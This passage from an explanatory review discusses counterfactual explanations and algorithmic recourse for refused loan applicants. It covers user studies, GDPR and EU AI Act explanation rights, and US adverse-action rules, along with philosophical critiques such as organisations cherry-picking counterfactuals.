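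The study also used only one search method and did not examine whether people could make the suggested changes. People cannot change a mushroom's smell, for example, so a metric that does not predict these ratings might still be useful for recourse.

### What satisfied people have in common

People's ratings of an explanation's other qualities predict their satisfaction with it much better than automated metrics do. In *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities*, Domnich, Veski and colleagues (2025) analysed ratings of 30 counterfactuals by 206 people, ten of whom they excluded for failing quality checks. In one scenario, a 31-year-old woman who worked 20 hours a week would have needed a bachelor's degree to earn an above-average salary.

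Participants rated counterfactual explanations on overall satisfaction and seven other qualities. A linear model predicting satisfaction from the seven ratings had an R² of 0.72 on held-out scenarios. The strongest predictors were feasibility (whether the changes were realistic) and trust (whether participants believed the changes would have the promised effect). With the other ratings held fixed, one extra point for either was associated with about 0.36 more points of satisfaction on a six-point scale. Completeness came next, at 0.17.

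All seven inputs are human ratings, so the high R² does not mean that a program could predict satisfaction. The same person also gave all the ratings for a scenario, so a good or bad first impression could have influenced every answer. The results do suggest that people care whether they could carry out the advice and whether it would work, and proximity does not measure either.

Trust in this sense can also be misplaced. The refused loan applicant might well believe that paying off debt from savings would get them the loan, even though this would not change their score.

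### Limits that people will not exceed

A distance measure adds up changes, so a large change in one feature can be acceptable if the others stay the same. Choudhury, Leicht and colleagues (2025), in *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations*, found that people often do not reason this way. In a pilot study, they showed 20 online workers pairs of options for reversing a loan refusal. The workers chose the option with the smaller total change in about 64 per cent of cases, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance. Their comments showed that they disagreed about which features were hard to change and sometimes picked an option only because the other required an impossibly large change.

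In the main study, researchers interviewed 41 people twice, for about an hour each time. They recruited most of them through a university and personal contacts. In the first interview, participants imagined being refused a loan in 25 scenarios and chose between two options in each. The researchers used these choices to estimate how hard each person found it to change income, credit score, employment, education and loan amount.

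In the second interview, when one option was closer by the person's own weights and the other was closer by ordinary distance, participants chose the first 80 per cent of the time. They chose a rounded target, such as $5,500, about as often as an exact one, such as $5,257.29.

The interviewer looked for limits by making the preferred option gradually harder. For example, a participant might prefer raising their monthly income from $5,000 to $5,500 to borrowing less. They would then consider $6,000, $6,500 and so on, until they switched to borrowing less or rejected both options. One participant would not accept an income rise above 20 per cent, because it would require a new job. Another ruled out credit scores above 780, which would take years of on-time payments.

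Choudhury and colleagues therefore propose a two-stage model in which people first reject every option that exceeds their limit for any feature, then choose the remaining option with the lowest weighted distance. Suppose the loan applicant would accept earning up to 4,000 euros more, paying off up to 6,000 of debt or saving up to 3,000 more. An income rise of 10,000 is the closest counterfactual by the distance measure used earlier, but it exceeds the applicant's limit. Saving 5,000 more also exceeds the limit, so the applicant would choose to pay off 5,000 of debt.

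This model's reported accuracy of 84.4 per cent covers only choices between acceptable options. Of the 369 scenarios used to look for limits, just 32 had two options that the participant found acceptable, and the model predicted the choice correctly in 27 of them. With so few cases, the true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 68 to 93 per cent. Choudhury and colleagues also developed the model from the same interviews, so it needs testing on new people.

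The other 337 scenarios may be more informative. In about nine out of ten cases, at most one of the two options was acceptable, so a limit determined the outcome regardless of distance. A lender can ask applicants for these limits instead of estimating them, and enter them as bounds on the search. However, Budde and colleagues' simulations showed that strict personal limits can leave many people with no valid option.

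### Preferring an explanation and doing better with it

Asking people which advice they prefer does not show which advice helps them most. Upadhyay, Lakkaraju and Gajos tested this with a planning task in *Counterfactual Explanations May Not Be the Best Algorithmic Recourse Approach* (2025). Participants played career counsellors for fictional students whose internship applications had failed. They saw a student's 0-to-5-star ratings in four skills and an explanation of the refusal. They then chose up to four courses from a three-semester timetable. Each course would add one star to a skill.

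The plan had to get the student accepted as soon as possible because the student was struggling to pay rent. Participants earned a bonus for successful plans and a larger one for quicker plans. The model that made the decisions did not use any information about the timetable or the rent.

The first experiment compared a counterfactual with reason codes, which lenders already use in credit scoring. The counterfactual showed one set of star ratings that would have led to acceptance, and the reason codes listed the three most important skills in order. Later experiments compared reason codes with a bar chart of feature attributions, and then with two counterfactuals side by side. About 100 people took part in each experiment, and everyone used both kinds of explanation.

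In half of the tasks in the first experiment, students could complete the counterfactual's courses in two semesters. In the other half, those courses took three semesters, although a different successful plan took only two. The table gives the average time for successful plans with this unfavourable timetable.

| Explanation compared with reason codes | Plans accepted | Accepted with reason codes | Semesters needed | Semesters with reason codes | Preferred it to reason codes |
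|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One counterfactual | 78.5% | 77.2% | 2.90 | 2.47 | 74% |
| Bar chart of attributions | 81.0% | 79.2% | 2.62 | 2.52 | 76% |
| Two counterfactuals | 88.1% | 72.3% | 2.95 | 2.36 | 75% |

Showing participants one counterfactual did not significantly increase the acceptance rate, and it made their plans slower. Successful plans took either two or three semesters. With the counterfactual they averaged 2.90, so about 10 per cent took only two, compared with about 53 per cent with reason codes. Most participants copied the counterfactual's courses. With reason codes, many saw that the most important skill was not available in the first semester and took more courses in the next skill on the list.

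Showing participants two counterfactuals instead of reason codes raised the acceptance rate by almost 16 percentage points. When one of the counterfactuals fitted the timetable, participants also made quicker plans, averaging 2.13 semesters compared with 2.34. But when neither fitted, almost everyone still followed one of them. Some participants wrote that they had no choice, though a quicker plan existed.

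About three quarters of participants nevertheless preferred the counterfactuals, which they praised for being specific. A lender that chose its explanations by surveying applicants would therefore have picked counterfactuals, even though they led to slower plans whenever they clashed with the student's circumstances.

The unfavourable timetable made this clash certain, so the experiment does not show how often one occurs in real life. When the timetable suited the counterfactual, participants did slightly better with the counterfactual than with reason codes (2.00 semesters compared with 2.08). The experiment also used a simple linear model in which more skill always helped. A ranked list would be much less useful for a model with strong interactions.

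Upadhyay and colleagues recommend that researchers look beyond counterfactuals, and that those who keep using them offer several. None of their experiments directly compared offering one counterfactual with offering two. The acceptance rate was higher with two, but the participants were different and the third experiment added a new kind of timetable.

### Feeling informed and predicting the model

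A person can also use an explanation to predict what the model will do in other cases. Researchers call this simulatability, and *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) describes two ways to test it. In forward simulation, someone sees an input and an explanation and predicts the model's output. In counterfactual simulation, they see the original input, output and explanation, then predict the output for an altered input. For instance, a loan applicant might learn that debt of 7 would have been low enough, then be asked what would happen if they paid off 3 and saved 2 more. An applicant who feels well informed by the explanation may still have no basis for an answer.

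Many studies measure only preferences. *From Facts to Foils* (2025), a study of automated homes and offices, had participants rank a causal explanation (the conditions that led to the system's action), a counterfactual one and no explanation in six scenes. Participants also rated how clear and useful the explanations were. Such answers can help a designer choose what to display, but they don't show whether people understood the system.

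*Features of Explainability* (2022), by Warren, Keane and Byrne, tested how well people could predict a system's decisions. Later papers agree that counterfactuals helped people do this better than no explanation did, but disagree about whether they helped more than causal explanations. Choudhury and colleagues write that they did, while Upadhyay and colleagues write that they did not. Domnich and colleagues add that people did not always prefer counterfactuals, though they gained a richer understanding from them.

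Papers also disagree about what a 2021 experiment by Wang and Yin found. According to Domnich and colleagues, counterfactuals improved people's understanding of the model without reliably increasing their confidence or trust. Upadhyay and colleagues instead report that feature-based explanations improved both understanding and trust, but only in a familiar task, predicting whether offenders would reoffend. These accounts are not a sound basis for saying that counterfactuals teach people more about a model than feature-based explanations do.

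People may also benefit from an explanation without learning to predict the model. Upadhyay and colleagues describe a 2023 study in which Celar and Byrne found that people made more accurate decisions of their own with counterfactuals than with causal explanations. In another study they cite, clinicians and laypeople were less likely to accept wrong assessments from an AI system when they saw counterfactuals rather than feature-based explanations. But in a third study, judges assessing defendants before trial first misinterpreted the counterfactuals and then ignored them.

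In all three studies, people use a model's output to make a decision about something else. A refused applicant instead has to change their own situation, and the internship experiment suggests that relying heavily on a counterfactual can harm their efforts.

### Imagined refusals and real applicants

The people in these recourse studies had little at stake. Choudhury and colleagues' participants imagined being refused, and Upadhyay and colleagues' participants advised invented students for bonuses of at most 10 cents per task. Someone who says they would never change jobs to get a loan might change jobs if they badly needed the money. Others might sincerely choose "pay off 5,000 euros" in an interview but give up after three months.

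Even studies of this kind are uncommon. Choudhury and colleagues cite a 2021 review in which only 21 per cent of studies of counterfactual methods tested them with users at all, and 7 per cent used such tests to compare methods. In 2022, *Personalized Algorithmic Recourse with Preference Elicitation* called evaluation on real users "still missing" from research on recourse. It explained that such a test needs a realistic situation in which a person feels that a machine has made an unfair decision about their own life.

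Some lenders already offer recourse. *Incentives to Offer Algorithmic Recourse* (2023) names Apple's credit card as a clear example. But none of these papers reports how many real applicants tried to follow such advice, how many finished, how long it took, or whether they got the loan and repaid it.

A lender could test which explanation works best by randomly giving some refused applicants reason codes and others one or several counterfactuals, then following everyone, including those who never reapply. This would not show whether offering recourse at all makes applicants better off. In the theoretical model from *Incentives to Offer Algorithmic Recourse*, it can make them worse off, partly because a lender may respond to more effective recourse by demanding more from applicants. Testing this would require comparing them with applicants to whom the lender offers no recourse.

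## Legal duties to explain, and the right to contest a decision

A lender that judged its explanations only by how many refused applicants later got a loan would overlook the applicants it should have approved. These people need an explanation that helps them overturn the refusal. Wachter and colleagues hoped that counterfactuals would help people understand a decision, contest it and change a future one. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh (2024) reply in *Explanation Hacking* that a counterfactual that serves one of these aims may fail another.

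### Good advice after an unlawful refusal

Suppose the lender takes 0.6 points off the score of anyone aged 62 or over. A 65-year-old applies with an income of 45, debt of 10 and savings of 4. The loan formula gives 0.15 points, the deduction for age lowers this to −0.45, and the lender refuses the loan. Two counterfactuals are true:

- With 4,500 euros less debt, the lender would have approved the loan.
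- If the applicant had been under 62, with the same finances, the lender would have approved the loan.

In the United States, this refusal would be unlawful. Regulation B, which implements the federal law against discrimination in lending, allows a statistically sound scoring system to use age, but not to count it against applicants aged 62 or over. An applicant who is told only about the debt may spend a year paying it off to offset an unlawful deduction for age.

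A program that searches for recourse will never return a counterfactual about age, because the analyst has marked age as unchangeable. Huang and Grote point out that the features a decision-maker is not allowed to use, such as race, gender and age, tend to be ones that people cannot change. They conclude that no single counterfactual can be expected to serve both recourse and contestation.

Recourse advice can also leave an error uncorrected. If a lender has recorded an applicant's debt incorrectly, advice to earn more would not reveal the error. Huang and Grote recommend that lenders show applicants their records, ask whether the records are correct, and run the application again after any correction.

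One definition of contestability is giving a person information they can use to demand that a decision be revoked. The information must show a serious possibility of error, enough to trigger a review, but it does not have to prove that the decision was wrong.

### The right to an explanation under the GDPR

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main data-protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. When an organisation relies on the contract or consent exception, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision.

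Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions. Legal scholars disagreed for years about whether this amounted to a right to an explanation. The Court of Justice of the European Union held that it does in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), case C-203/22.

The case began when a mobile phone operator refused a customer a contract costing 10 euros a month. An automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found her insufficiently creditworthy. When she asked for an explanation, the agency told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight. It also gave her a score that indicated very good credit standing, which contradicted the refusal. The agency claimed that trade secrecy exempted it from saying more.

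In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court had already held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if another company draws strongly on it. The customer could therefore demand an explanation from the agency as well as the phone operator.

An expert appointed by a court in Vienna thought the customer should receive her data, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted the agency to give her a list of scores from the surrounding 12 months so that she could check its account. The Court of Justice instead held that she was entitled to a concise and intelligible explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data.

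Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this standard, because they are not concise and intelligible enough. A lender therefore cannot fulfil its duty by handing over a forest with 15,500 nodes. The judges also held that a system's complexity does not excuse an organisation from explaining it.

### What the judgment means for counterfactuals

The judges said that, for profiling of the kind in this case, the Vienna court could find it sufficiently transparent and intelligible to tell the customer how far a variation in her data would have led to a different result. This supports the use of counterfactuals but does not require them. The judges left the Vienna court to decide whether such information is enough.

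A single counterfactual may not be enough, because the judgment also requires that people can understand which of their personal data the organisation used. A loan applicant who is told "With debt of 7 we would have approved you" does not learn that the lender also used income and savings. A safer explanation would list all three figures and describe how changes in each would have affected the decision.

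The judges said the right's main purpose is to let people express their views on an automated decision and contest it. By that reasoning, an explanation that mentions only what the applicant can change would serve this purpose poorly if age or another unchangeable feature had affected the result.

The right to check one's data for mistakes comes separately from the opening words of Article 15(1), which give people access to the data themselves. Someone whose debt the lender has recorded wrongly can therefore ask for the record instead of hoping that a counterfactual will reveal the error. The judges added that if the agency's actual assessment differed from the score it disclosed, its duty would include explaining the difference.

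An organisation that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret, or other people's personal data, must give the disputed information to the supervisory authority or a court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person may see. The judges held that the GDPR does not allow a blanket rule like the one in Austrian law, which had generally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret.

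### Article 86 of the AI Act

Article 22 covers only decisions based solely on automated processing, so it does not apply when a loan officer considers a score along with other evidence and makes a real decision. Article 86 of the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, covers many such cases.

It applies when an organisation bases a decision on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III of the Act, except for systems used in critical infrastructure. The list includes systems for recruitment and education, and Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules* notes that systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness are also high-risk. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects on a person, and that person must believe that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights.

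Under Article 86 of the EU AI Act, a person significantly affected by a decision based on the output of certain high-risk AI systems can ask the organisation for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in the decision procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The article does not mention counterfactuals. It applies only where EU law does not already provide this right. An applicant refused a loan by a fully automated system would rely mainly on the GDPR, so the article matters most when a human makes the final decision.

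Article 86 was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus on AI amended the Act in 2026 and postponed many of the rules on high-risk systems. William Fry's *EU Digital Omnibus Proposal Key AI Proposals* (2025) reproduces the European Commission's proposed wording, under which Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III would apply to Annex III systems from 2 December 2027 at the latest. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so the proposal would not have moved its date. AKOS's *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a summary by the Slovenian communications regulator, describes the change as a new timetable for the obligations concerning high-risk systems.

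This suggests that Article 86 has applied since August 2026, but only the wording of the adopted law can confirm it. Even if the date did not change, a lender might argue that the right has no effect yet, because the rule that classifies Annex III systems as high-risk is in Section 1 of Chapter III, one of the sections the proposal postponed.

The delay could also make the right harder to use. Under Article 26(11), organisations must tell people when they use a high-risk system to make or assist with decisions about them. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission announced Proposal for Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation* (2025) lists this duty among those whose start date the proposal would change. An applicant could therefore have a right to an explanation before the AI Act requires the lender to tell them that such a system was involved.

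### Principal reasons under United States law

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act prohibits discrimination in lending and entitles refused applicants to a statement of reasons. Under Regulation B, the statement must be specific and give the principal reasons for the refusal, so "You did not reach our minimum score" is not enough. According to the official commentary, more than four reasons are unlikely to help the applicant, and the lender does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against them. It can write "length of residence", for example, without adding that the period was too short.

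The lender must give its actual reasons. According to the commentary, as quoted by CDIA, a trade association for consumer-data companies, it must do so even if the applicant cannot see how a factor relates to creditworthiness.

The commentary allows several ways of selecting reasons from a scoring system. The lender can compare the applicant's points for each factor with the average for people who only just passed, or with the average for all applicants. The factors on which the applicant falls furthest behind are the principal reasons. For the refused loan applicant with an income of 40, debt of 12 and savings of 2, the comparison might look like this:

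| Factor | Applicant's points | Average, people who just passed | Average, all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 2.0 | 2.2 | 2.5 |
| Debt | −1.2 | −0.8 | −1.1 |
| Savings | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

The applicant loses the most points on debt (0.4) when compared with people who just passed, but on income (0.5) when compared with all applicants. The lender could truthfully give either "too much debt" or "income too low" as the main reason, depending on which comparison it uses.

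The counterfactual "with 5,000 euros less debt we would have approved you" gives an amount, whereas "too much debt" could mean 500 or 50,000 euros. It also does not depend on a comparison group. But a counterfactual need not name a principal reason. "With 5,000 euros more in savings we would have approved you" is equally true, although this applicant has more savings than the average person who just passed. If a lender chose the principal reasons by comparing the applicant with that average, sending only the savings counterfactual would leave out those reasons, debt and income. The lender could send both the reasons and a counterfactual.

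The rule works best when a few factors account for most of a refusal. If a model gives 1,000 factors equal weight, no four of them stand out as the principal reasons.

### The withdrawn circulars on complex models

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal agency that oversees consumer lending, addressed complex models in two circulars. According to the law firm Venable (2023), the CFPB advised in the 2022 circular that the notice requirements apply to all credit decisions, even if a lender does not understand its own model well enough to meet them.

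The 2023 circular concerned the checklist of reasons on the bureau's sample forms. Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB revisits adverse action notice requirements when using artificial intelligence* (2023) quotes the circular's answer that lenders may not rely on the checklist when the listed reasons do not accurately and specifically identify why they refused someone. Some lenders use data that seem unrelated to repayment, so a standard phrase such as "insufficient income" might hide the real reason.

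The bureau withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, according to the CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance*. The Act and Regulation B still require lenders to give specific principal reasons, with no exception for complex models, and a court could reach the same conclusions as the circulars. But applicants can no longer cite the circulars as the bureau's current position. The European rule is more secure because it comes from a binding judgment that an agency cannot withdraw.

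### Recourse and the ability to plan

Laws that require reasons or explanations do not necessarily require advice on how to get a different decision. In *The Philosophical Basis of Algorithmic Recourse* (2020), Venkatasubramanian and Alfano give a moral argument for offering such advice. People pursue long-term goals through a series of smaller plans, such as getting a loan to buy a home near a new job. To choose these plans sensibly, they need to know which steps will work.

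A person with recourse can reverse unfavourable decisions across a range of circumstances, not just win one appeal by luck, and can rely on this ability when making plans. This assumes that the advice on how to reverse a decision will still hold when the person acts on it.

Sullivan and Kasirzadeh object that recourse can shift responsibility onto the person who received the decision. In their example, a fire spreads through a block of flats because the developer used flammable materials that broke safety regulations. The landlord could truthfully tell the tenants that the fire would not have spread if they had kept furniture and books away from the walls and installed several fountains. The tenants could follow this advice in their next home, but it conceals who was at fault. In the same way, advice to repay debt presupposes that the model treated the applicant fairly.

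Sullivan and Kasirzadeh accept that the applicant is sometimes responsible. If a fair model refuses someone who has borrowed too much, advice to borrow less does not hide anyone else's fault. But the applicant cannot tell from the advice alone whether the model was fair.

They also object that advice can impose values. A recommendation to cut "non-essential" spending may treat church donations or family gatherings as dispensable. A defender of recourse could answer that "5,000 euros less debt" leaves the applicant free to decide how to find the money. This answer is good for a bare counterfactual but weaker for a detailed plan.

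A further objection is that organisations can search through thousands of true counterfactuals for one that suits them. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh call this "explanation hacking" and compare it to p-hacking, in which researchers try different analyses until one gives a statistically significant result. They recommend that organisations register in advance how they will choose counterfactuals, and then keep to that method.

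### Understanding a decision before trying to change it

Sullivan and Kasirzadeh would put understanding first. If age was the most influential factor in a refusal, the bank should say so, even though applicants cannot change their age. They argue that this also helps people plan, because someone who learns that an option is closed can pursue another. The bank could still add advice on debt, but should call it a recommendation, not an explanation.

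Sullivan and Kasirzadeh argue that real understanding requires knowing the core reasons for a decision, and that a peripheral counterfactual, like the one about fountains, adds almost nothing even if it is true. However, they do not provide a method for finding the core reasons, and a complex model may not have any that consist of particular features. In the parity model, all ten features matter equally, and only the rule itself explains the decision.

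Huang and Grote add that even the main reason may not be enough for someone who wants to contest a decision. They imagine a job applicant, Kenji, whom a company would have hired if he had either had one more year of experience or been white. Experience may be the smaller change by the company's measure, but they argue that Kenji should be able to challenge the decision because race affected it.

Checking for such effects can take many counterfactuals. A model might still reject a woman of colour if she were white or if she were a man, but accept her if she were a white man. For k yes-or-no characteristics, there are 2ᵏ − 1 combinations of changes to test, which is 3 for two characteristics and 1,023 for ten.

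Even with the right counterfactual, a person contesting a decision may need other evidence. Huang and Grote discuss Kyle Behm, a man with bipolar disorder whom employers rejected for low-skilled service jobs after personality tests. To contest a rejection, it would not be enough for Behm to show that better test results would have got him an interview. He would also have to show that his condition had lowered his results and was not relevant to the work. Huang and Grote therefore suggest that case workers with legal, statistical and specialist knowledge help people choose what to ask and interpret the answers.

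Their proposal to let people test their own counterfactuals may be compatible with Sullivan and Kasirzadeh's call to stop exploring counterfactuals case by case, although the two seem to conflict. Explanation hacking is mainly a danger when the organisation chooses the explanation after seeing the options, so a lender could fix its own method in advance and still give each applicant a limited number of queries.

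Providing case workers and allowing repeated queries costs money, may expose business secrets, and holds algorithms to a higher standard than many human decision-makers meet. Some critics would prefer independent institutions to certify that a model is safe. Huang and Grote reply that certification leaves individuals with no way to act for themselves, though they do not say how much expense the right to an explanation would justify. A certified model that is right 95 per cent of the time is still wrong about 5 people in every 100, and certification does not help those five show the error.
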